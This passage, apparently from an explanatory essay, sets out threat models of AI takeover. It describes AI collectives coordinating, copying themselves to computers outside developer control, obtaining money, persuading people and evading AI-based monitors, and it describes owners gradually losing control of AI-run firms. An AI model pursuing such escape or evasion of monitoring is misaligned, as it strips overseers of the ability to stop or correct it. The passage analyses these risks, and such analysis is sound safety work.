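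The instances would also need to act together. Bostrom expected copies to have similar goals. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition among copied human minds would favour groups whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Today's AI models are not copies of human brains, but some of the OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. Ngo thinks different goals within a collective could make it less goal-directed than an equally capable single AI, but he warns that competition between its members could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

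Finally, the group would need enough practical power to keep running when people tried to stop it. It might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, obtain money, or persuade people to help. It would also have to get past people using other AI systems to watch for such behaviour. Those systems would be less useful if they had the same weights and blind spots as the group.

People could also lose control gradually. In the firms Patel imagines, the AI staff would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know "roughly nothing". The owners might keep their legal rights but be unable to judge the decisions made in their name. This would require the owners to keep delegating decisions they could no longer check, but it would not require the AI staff to want power.
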